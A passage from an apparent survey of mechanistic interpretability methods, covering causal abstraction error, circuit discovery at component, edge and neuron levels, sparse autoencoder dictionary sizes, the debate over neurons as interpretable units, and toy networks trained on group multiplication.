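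CAE differs from interchange accuracy in three main ways. It can compare intermediate variables as well as the output, it can set several variables at once to values that no input produces, and it sometimes replaces the values of omitted parts with random noise. In one controlled experiment, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the broken explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. If the base is x = 3 and the source is x = 5, swapping m gives z = 13 in both, and the outputs match for every other swap too. Interchange accuracy is therefore perfect, but CAE also compares m, which is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation when x = 3.

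This explanation is wrong only because the benchmark fixes the translation of m in advance. If we translated each value of m as 1.5 times itself, the two models would match exactly.

The random noise exposes a different kind of mistake. In another experiment, the explanation is that x determines m and m determines y, and it omits two other variables, a and b. In the broken case, y is also true whenever a and b differ. They never differ in normal operation, so the error appears only when someone disturbs them separately. Interchange accuracy and the versions of CAE without noise did not detect it.

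For the noise test, the researcher must say why each missing part was left out of the explanation. The equality circuit with B1 and B2 leaves out the second layer of the hand-built network, but noise there would change the answer because that layer carries out the last step. The benchmark treats parts like this layer as internal to the explanation and applies noise only to parts that have no effect according to the explanation. Eight of the ten systems have no such parts, so the evidence for testing them comes mainly from the logic circuit, the gene network and two of the controlled experiments.

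CAE usually needed only about 30 interventions to detect a broken explanation, but rare errors take more. In the transformer built from a known program for ranking the numbers in a list, the broken explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, so the number of tests needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. An error that affects one case in a thousand takes thousands of tests to find reliably.

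More than one explanation can have a low error. The benchmark includes correct descriptions of the MOS 6502 both as logic gates and as the instructions a programmer would use. Méloux and colleagues also prove, under certain conditions on how the interventions are sampled, that when one abstraction is built on another, the total error is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. So if the detailed explanation has zero error and the coarser one is an exact abstraction of it, the coarser one has zero error too.

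Cross-cutting explanations can also both have zero error. For example, the algorithm with only B1 and the algorithm with only B2 both do, as long as the researcher treats the units for the dropped variable as internal. CAE can rule out an algorithm whose variables do not fit the network, but it cannot rank these two. Méloux and colleagues leave the question of which valid explanation is simplest or most useful to future work.

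## Circuits drawn at the level of components, edges and neurons

The studies in the previous section worked top-down, from algorithms written in advance. Most circuits research works bottom-up, drawing the network as a graph and removing every part that a behaviour doesn't need. Researchers don't have to name variables in advance, but the graph they choose determines which parts can appear in the explanation.

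### What counts as a part

Circuit-finding methods usually work with pairs of prompts. The most common test case is the *indirect object* task, the gift-giving task that Sutter and colleagues used. For "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a pen to", the right answer is "Anna", and a corrupted version of the prompt swaps the names so that the answer changes. The method performs an interchange intervention on one part of the model, with the corrupted prompt as the source, and measures how much the output changes. ACDC, an early automatic method, does this one edge at a time and removes the edges that make little difference. Faster methods, such as EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching), estimate the effect of every part at once using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation.

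The size of a circuit depends on how the researcher draws the graph. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m each have 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a graph of Pythia-160m with 11,467 edges, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,500. Each attention head reads the residual stream three times, to compute its queries, keys and values, and most of the difference arises because the larger graph has a separate edge for each read. A circuit with 4% of the edges therefore has about 460 edges in the smaller graph and about 1,300 in the larger one.

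The word "neuron" is ambiguous too. An MLP block has a wide layer of hidden units, whose activations it compresses into the numbers it adds to the stream. Researchers have called both the hidden units and the output numbers neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Circuits made of hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output numbers. They suggest this is because the block applies its activation function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages concepts to line up with single units, while nothing ties a concept to a single output number. With RelP, about 200 hidden units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had used the output numbers,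 which made neurons look like a much worse choice of node than they are.

Software can hide this choice. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that offers thirteen circuit-finding methods and lets the user choose between whole components and neurons. By default, an MLP "neuron" in this library is one of the MLP's output values, and a separate option selects the hidden units. ACDC has no neuron setting because it only decides which edges between named components to keep.

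### The same tasks at two levels

Li and Subramani drew circuits at both the component and neuron levels for the same models and tasks. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters. Each model had 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons (hidden MLP units).

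For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They measured *reuse*, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured the *specificity gap*, which is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss when the circuit of one of the other five tasks is set to zero instead.

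| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

At both levels, removing a task's circuit usually did more harm than removing a random set of nodes of the same size and type, so both kinds of circuit would pass this standard test. The same was true when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

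Suppose an MLP block has six hidden units. Units 1 and 2 matter for 47 + 63, units 3 and 4 for 18 + 25, and units 5 and 6 for a logic question. At the component level, both sums use the same block, so addition seems to have one stable circuit, but that circuit isn't specific to addition because the logic question uses the block too. At the neuron level, the two sums share no units, so no single small circuit recurs from one sum to the next. Yet units 1 to 4 together are specific to addition, since setting them to zero would damage addition without affecting logic. Whether addition has its own circuit, and whether different sums use the same one, therefore depends on whether the circuit is drawn with blocks or units.

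Some of the overlap between circuits comes from the method. The top 10% of components in Gemma 2 2B is 24, and on addition an average of 23.7 of these were among the model's 26 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so such circuits could hardly differ between tasks. But under EAP-IG, two tasks' circuits in the Llama and Qwen models shared only 45% to 49% of their combined components, and the specificity gap was still below 3 points, so the method does not explain the whole result. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in all six circuits. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker.

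The result weakens the common practice of treating overlap between two circuits as evidence that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium that drew this inference because the circuits for the indirect object task and a task about coloured objects had 78% of their attention heads in common. But if unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions also share most of their components, the overlap might only show that the model needs those components for almost every task.

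Two tasks did not fit the pattern. When Li and Subramani removed only the parts of the addition circuit that were not shared with another task, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Some components therefore specialise in addition, which the test on whole circuits did not show. In the indirect object task, removing the neuron-level circuit did not change accuracy, probably because the nodes common to most prompts respond to the sentence template, while the nodes that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

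They found evidence for this explanation in Gemma-2-2B, where they also ran a preliminary test with sparse autoencoder features as nodes. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17% for features and 9% for neurons, so features were about as specific as neurons but gained little of the consistency of components.

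The circuit also depended on the attribution method, and at the component level, changing the method altered it more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined nodes, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Scoring by component or by edge

After a method has selected a circuit's edges, the researcher must still decide which connections to leave intact when testing the circuit. Suppose the circuit has a single edge, from attention head H to MLP block M, and H also feeds thirty other components. *Edge-level evaluation* passes H's real output to M and its corrupted output to the other thirty. *Source-level evaluation* passes the real output to all thirty-one, because H is in the circuit. Most studies have used source-level evaluation, which keeps many connections that the method did not select.

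*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two tests on a copying task. The model is given five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must produce the sixth. The rule is the same whichever words appear. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

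In the four larger models, rare words produced larger circuits than common ones, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which made the circuits look specialised. But in the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, circuits shared 39% of their combined edges within a band and 37% across bands, so two runs on the same kind of input disagreed almost as much as two runs on different kinds.

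Transfer tests can show whether such differences matter. The researchers took the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. In Pythia-1.4b, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 points on the condition they came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one, while the same number of random edges added 1 to 3 points. So edges labelled as specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words.

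In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits. The researchers call the mismatch *phantom specialization*. The model seems to have several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the input can affect which ones ACDC keeps.

In Pythia-1.4b, the edges found in all five conditions reached only 12% accuracy by the edge-level test but about 97% by the source-level test, so someone using only the source-level test could conclude that these edges are enough to perform the task. The difference was 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The 85-point figure applies to these shared edges, though, and not to a typical published circuit. The full circuits in the same model already scored 88% at the edge level, which left less room for the source-level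 test to inflate their accuracy.

The edge-level test sometimes gives the higher score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the hand-derived circuit for the indirect object task and found substantially higher scores when ablating edges than when ablating nodes. With edges specified separately for each token position, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. This could happen if ablating more edges also removes some that work against the right answer. A score should therefore be reported with the ablation method used.

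### Whether the tests could detect a real difference

To check that the transfer test could detect specialisation, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. A token at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a query and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table learned in training. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers.

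The procedure distinguished the two routes in all six models. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The test can therefore detect a clean separation between components, but pretrained models may contain subtler ones.

The researchers also repeated the core tests on subject–verb agreement, with 75 more circuits. These circuits also differed but transferred broadly. Low-frequency words did not produce larger circuits this time, so that finding may be specific to copying.

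In another test, they swapped the residual stream between prompts from different bands, with an accuracy of at least 94% in the four larger models. The test is less informative than that accuracy suggests, because they swapped the whole stream at the last position, in the layer where swaps worked best, which was late in every model. By then the stream may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed however the model had computed it.

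ACDC, as the researchers ran it, keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together. If two kinds of input use the same edge at different positions, their circuits will look the same and transfer well. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) instead treat the same component at different positions as different nodes. For texts of varying length, they group tokens into spans that play the same role, such as the subject of a sentence. Their circuits reproduced the behaviour better than circuits of the same size that ignored position. A partial check in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found small but consistent differences between bands in where the shared edges mattered.

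The second limit is that a component can contain different features for different inputs. The transfer tests show that the bands use interchangeable connections between components, but not that the components perform the same computation for each band. Experiments by Liu and colleagues in 2025, which the researchers cite, give some evidence of a difference. They found that Pythia and GPT-2 process rare words with coordinated groups of neurons scattered through shared MLP layers. Word frequency can therefore affect which neurons a model uses without changing which components it needs.

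### Different circuits at the same level

Circuits can differ even when the level stays the same. Chen and colleagues kept the model, graph and scoring method fixed, found one circuit for the indirect object task, and searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96. With all other edges in the network set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. The researchers also found a circuit with three edges, and could find another good circuit after ruling out any one of those edges. A researcher who sees a circuit change between levels therefore needs to know how much it changes between searches at one level.

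It is less clear whether both circuits operate in the intact network. Without the first circuit, the network still has 1,193 of the second circuit's edges, but it prefers the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing between two names. If the second circuit were a backup for the first, we would expect a better result. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or each circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

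### Searching several levels at once

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, worry about the second possibility. They argue that a search that sets activations to zero may build a new solution out of the network's parts instead of uncovering the one the network uses. Their method puts corrupted activations in place of the removed parts, which supply misleading information and not just silence, and searches at several levels in one training run:

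1. Attach an adjustable number between 0 and 1, a *mask*, to every attention block, MLP block, attention head and neuron. A value of 1 passes on the activation from the normal prompt, a value of 0 passes on the corrupted one, and values in between mix the two.
2. Train the masks to keep the model's answers and output probabilities close to the original, with a penalty for every mask that stays open.
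3. Round each mask to 0 or 1. If a block's mask is 0, remove everything inside it too.

They used GPT-2 to compare the method with edge pruning, which learns masks for the edges between components. The three tasks were the indirect object task, matching a pronoun to a name, and completing a date so that a war ends after it begins.

| Task | MLP blocks removed | Hidden MLP units removed | Accuracy | Accuracy with edge pruning |
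|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 50% | 73.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Pronouns | 75% | 91.1% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Dates | 50% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 97.0% |

Edge pruning removed no MLP blocks or hidden units on any task. This is partly because Haider and colleagues counted a block and all its hidden units as part of the circuit if even one edge connected to it. But it also reflects a limit of the component graph, which cannot show that most of a block's units are unnecessary. A search over neurons alone would have the opposite problem, because it would have to close thousands of separate masks to remove a whole block.

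Haider and colleagues' smaller circuits matched the original model's full output probabilities less closely than the edge-pruned circuits did on all three tasks, by a wide margin on the first two and only slightly on dates. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on whether the right answer beats the wrong one.

The method also produced differently shaped circuits for different tasks. The date circuit skipped layers 2 to 5 entirely, and the pronoun circuit kept MLP blocks only in layers 0, 3 and 7. This is hard to reconcile with Li and Subramani, whose component circuits were much the same for every task. Their circuits always began with a fixed share of the nodes, which in some models was enough to include nearly every MLP block, while the masks allowed circuit size to vary by task. The models and tasks also differed. Haider and colleagues did not test whether removing one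 task's circuit affected performance on another, so the distinctive parts of their circuits could also matter to other tasks.

Because all the masks are on nodes, the method shows which parts a task needs but not which of them exchange information, so two circuits with the same neurons but different connections would look identical. Haider and colleagues pruned edges afterwards on two tasks, but this removed only about 4 percentage points more of the edges.

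## Features learned at different dictionary sizes

Engineers decide how many components and neurons a network has, but not how many features. A researcher who wants to explain the network using features has to find them first, and the most common tool for this requires choosing in advance how many to look for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a small model that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It takes the list of activations x at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and rewrites it in two steps. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form:

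f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step computes a list f of *latents*, and the function σ sets most of them to zero and lets none go negative. A latent is active on an input if its value is above zero. The second step multiplies each latent by its own direction in activation space (a column of W_dec) and adds the results, plus a constant. These directions are the *dictionary*, and their number is the *dictionary size*. Training minimises

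‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, S(f), increases as more latents activate or their activations grow, and λ sets its weight. This penalty leads the SAE to activate only a few latents on each input, and researchers interpret each latent by reading the texts that activate it. Without the penalty, the SAE could use all its latents on every input, and nothing would favor directions that match concepts a person could name.

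This formula doesn't fix the dictionary size. Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs on the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, which holds 768 numbers per token. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents. Latents in a small dictionary tend to be broad because each has to cover many different inputs, while a large dictionary has room for narrow ones.

The standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), a study of a small one-layer language model. One dictionary had a single feature for text in base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three features instead, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Similarly, a smaller dictionary had a feature for mathematical text in general, while a larger one had features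 for particular kinds of mathematics.

### Why the broad feature disappears

The larger dictionary doesn't keep the base64 feature alongside the narrower ones. Dorrell (2026) explains why in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, for SAEs whose penalty is the sum of the latents' values.

Suppose the network stores a hierarchy, representing a base64 letter as p + l, a base64 digit as p + d and encoded text as p + t. Here p stands for "base64", and all four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The table compares three dictionaries on a base64 letter, before any adjustment training would make to shrink the latents.

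| Latents in the dictionary | Active on a base64 letter | Squared error | Sum of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for the average of the three kinds | that one | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| Base64, letters, digits, encoded text | base64 and letters | 0 | 2 |
| Base64 letters, base64 digits, base64 encoded text | base64 letters | 0 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary matches the network's own hierarchy, but training favours the third because it reconstructs the activations equally well with a smaller penalty. Dorrell proves more generally that no feature in an optimal dictionary turns on only while another is active. The letters feature in the second dictionary violates this condition because it never appears without the base64 feature. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" satisfy the condition easily, as do features that vary over their full range whether or not the others are on.

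Splitting is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a general notion of base64. The same reasoning applies to *feature absorption*, in which a broad feature remains but does not fire on some of the cases that a narrower feature covers.

Dorrell also finds that as the dictionary grows, the categories get finer until each ray of data, meaning a set of activations that differ only in strength, has its own concept. The objective therefore sets no natural dictionary size. In tests on real SAEs, the optimality conditions held on the SAEs' training data and failed increasingly on data less like it, which suggests that the features reflect the training texts as well as the network.

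### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

In 2023 many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues expressed this hope as three requirements for a *canonical* set of units. The set must be unique, complete (it leaves no feature out) and *atomic* (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call *SAE stitching*:

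1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the latent in the smaller SAE whose direction is most similar. Cosine similarity measures this, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.
2. If the best similarity is below a threshold, class the latent as *novel* and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise class it as a *reconstruction* latent. Adding it would usually make the reconstruction worse, because the combined dictionary would count the same information twice. Instead, swap it for the similar latents in the smaller SAE, moving whole groups where several latents resemble one another.

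Adding novel latents reduced the error on average, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely rather than just describing it coarsely. Swapping in the reconstruction latents also reduced the error, with fewer active latents. By repeating the two steps, Leask and colleagues could move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288, doubling the size four times. They also applied the method to two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

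Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which is the reverse of splitting. To illustrate why, Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. To represent a blue square, a dictionary of six latents, one per colour and one per shape, needs two active latents, while a dictionary of nine, one per combination, needs only one. If the dictionary is large enough, the penalty on active latents therefore favours a "blue square" latent over separate "blue" and "square" latents.

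"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the dictionary of another SAE, to test whether latents in trained SAEs can be broken down further. The meta-SAE takes each direction in the original dictionary as an input and is trained to reconstruct it from a few directions of its own. The direction for a latent that responds to Einstein split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. These directions resembled the latents of smaller SAEs.

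A small dictionary leaves out some features, and a larger one includes more of them but also has more compound features. Leask and colleagues conclude that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce canonical units, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" has two weaknesses in its evidence. It separates novel latents from reconstruction latents by a similarity threshold, which was set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after looking at the data. Also, both of its methods, SAE stitching and meta-SAEs, examine the dictionaries, not what the network does with the features. The Einstein direction may lie close to a sum of "scientist" and "Germany" because texts about Einstein concern both, even if some later part of the network responds to Einstein in particular. Decomposing the direction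 can't show whether the network does this, but intervening on the network could.

### The case for atoms

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that true features exist. They start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network's activations are sums of directions, one for each concept, or feature, present in the input. In their version, the activations for a text x are f(x) = Az(x), where the columns of A are the directions and z(x) gives the strength of each feature in the text. There may be many more features than activations, but at most K are present in any one text, and the directions are distinct enough that the features can be recovered from the sum.

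Their first theorem is that, if such a dictionary exists and its features combine freely enough, it is the only efficient one. Any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly needs more features per text, unless it has fewer features in total, in which case some text needs at least twice as many. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save effort with a single word for the pair, but would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a lone tree. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are better as soon as the two occur apart.

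Nine compound latents can describe each coloured shape with one feature instead of two, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because the example violates its assumptions. The theorem requires every combination of K features to occur, with strengths that vary independently. In the example, nothing is both blue and red, and if blue and square always occur at equal strength, a single direction for "blue square" captures the pair exactly. How much the theorem implies about language models therefore depends on how freely their features combine, which is hard to establish without already knowing the features.

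A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small. If the dictionary is allowed the right number of active features per text, it recovers the most common atoms in its training data, and more of them as it grows. The result also holds, with an adjustment, when some features only occur alongside a broader one. This leads to the prediction that a broad feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is larger still, which is where the theory differs most from the usual account of feature splitting.

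That differs from Dorrell's result because the two theories assume different penalties. In the SAEs that Dorrell analyses, every active latent adds to the penalty, so merging "base64" with "letters" always lowers it. Peng and colleagues let the dictionary use up to K latents without penalty, so merging the two gains nothing as long as K is large enough to cover both. Their theory gives no direct way to know K for a real network. They report from simulations that the choice of K matters but need not be exact.

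The theory was tested by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with nine dictionary sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models. These models turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Features of a small SAE persist in all larger ones | About 70% of features at size 4K had matches at 8K, 16K, 32K, 65K and 131K |
| SAEs trained on different data share features | Pairs of SAEs trained on five kinds of data shared 26% to 59% of features |
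| Large SAEs recover broad and narrow features together | Across three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was highest at 65K or 131K |

The baseline for the second prediction was principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most. Its directions mostly did not match at all between datasets, with a maximum match of 15%. The third result is the weakest as it stands, because a dictionary with more latents has more chances to contain a match for any given concept. The cases in which recovery of a broad feature first fell and then rose, as the theory predicts, are stronger evidence.

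The 70% figure also means that about 30% of the features at size 4K lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream in the middle of GPT-2, which has to support the prediction of the next token. An embedding does not, so the theory might hold for one and fail for the other.

Hewitt (2026) doubts the hypothesis itself. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, a single trained vector steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added to the activations. Two other vectors steer towards different tasks, but their sum steers towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a vector's direction stands for a concept and its length for the concept's intensity. These results are less direct evidence against the hypothesis of Peng and colleagues, which concerns activations that real texts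 produce, because a trained steering vector may push the network into states that no text produces.

### Whether split features conflict

The single base64 feature and the three narrower ones are nested descriptions if the broad feature is active exactly when at least one of the narrow ones is. Merging the three then gives back the broad feature, and two researchers who report different features do not disagree. Absorption breaks this relation because the broad feature is inactive on some inputs where a narrow feature is active.

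The two descriptions may not both work as causal models, even though their labels are nested. The broad feature passes the consistency condition only if all three kinds of base64 have the same effect on the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. It may be enough to explain why the model continues with more base64 rather than English, but it would fail to explain the exact next character if that depends on whether the last one was a digit.

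In the coloured-shapes example, by contrast, colour and shape are cross-cutting classifications, and the nine compounds are their common refinement. The six colour and shape latents together already determine the compound, and the compound determines them, so the nine-latent dictionary makes no finer distinctions than the six-latent one. The dictionaries differ in what can change independently. For a blue square, setting "blue" to zero removes the colour and leaves the shape, while setting "blue square" to zero removes both. If later layers respond to shape whatever the colour, the six-latent dictionary describes them with one latent per shape, and the nine-latent dictionary needs three. The claim that one of these dictionaries contains the network's own units therefore conflicts with the same claim about the other, and interventions can test it.

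In practice, a larger SAE usually keeps some features from a smaller one, splits others, combines others and adds new ones. Two whole dictionaries are therefore rarely nested, even when many of their features are.

### Neurons as fixed units

Using neurons as the units avoids the choice of dictionary size, since the network has a fixed number of them. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons because many seemed *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In late 2026, after Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, several researchers argued that this judgment of neurons was wrong.

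The most widely read argument is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate *poles*. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that extend their original role step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

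Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and how finely one divides concepts, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are the same. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. Someone who labels it "the Titanic" would count these as extra functions, but they may all fit the label "famous ships and their era".

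The explanation also depends on whether one describes a neuron by its inputs or by its effect. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when it fires does not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The 1% figure doesn't rule out a neuron that contributes one concept in some texts and a different one in others.

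They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron-level explanation of one fact can therefore be readable and still have many parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

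*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines how many parts an explanation of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though this was an easy test because the comparison passages were random text.

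inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured the same kind of sparsity in 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary (dense) models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times. Larger models are thus sparser in proportion and harder to describe in full. This test did not check whether the neurons have one job each, and inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

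According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also an author of the SAE stitching study, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

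In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects transformers to pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, a researcher could read the MLP blocks neuron by neuron but would still need something like an SAE for the residual stream.

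Size also affects the level of detail when the variables are neurons instead of dictionary features. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, a single car neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A network's width therefore affects the level of detail in a similar way to a dictionary's size.

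## Networks trained on group multiplication and modular addition

Researchers have also disagreed about the right variables in networks small enough to study completely. Three teams trained the same kind of one-hidden-layer network on the same mathematical task, and each described a different algorithm. The first two accounts looked incompatible until the third team explained how they were related.

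### Groups, cosets and representations

The task is to multiply elements of a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and the bracketing of a longer product must not affect the result. The six ways of rearranging three cards in three slots, called *permutations*, form a group. The product xy means doing y first and then x, and the order matters. For example, if x swaps the cards in slots 2 and 3, and y swaps those in slots 1 and 2, then xy moves the card in slot 1 to slot 2 and then to slot 3, but yx moves it only to slot 2.

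A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside a group. For example, the permutation that does nothing and the one that swaps slots 1 and 2 form a subgroup of the six permutations. They are the only two that leave slot 3 alone. The *cosets* of a subgroup divide the group into parts of equal size. This subgroup's left cosets sort the six permutations into three pairs by where they send the card in slot 3, and its right cosets sort them by which card ends up in slot 3.

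A *representation* gives each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices matches multiplying the two elements. The simplest one for permutations uses zeros and ones. The swap of slots 1 and 2 becomes

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which here counts the cards that stay in place. It is 1 for this swap and 3 for the permutation that does nothing. All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so we can split that direction off. The remainder is a two-dimensional representation, in which the permutations act as the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. A representation that cannot be split further is *irreducible*.

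The 120 permutations of five cards form the group S5. Each permutation can be written as a 5×5 matrix that leaves the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional *standard representation*, in which the trace of a permutation's matrix is one less than the number of cards that stay in place. The *sign representation* assigns each permutation 1 if it consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if it consists of an odd number.

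The networks take two permutations, x and y, and score each of the 120 possible answers. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(L(x) + R(y)), where L and R are each a list of 120 learned numbers. The output weights turn the hidden units' activations into scores.

### Multiplying matrices or counting cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. With ρ as the symbol for a representation, their algorithm has three steps:

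1. Convert x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
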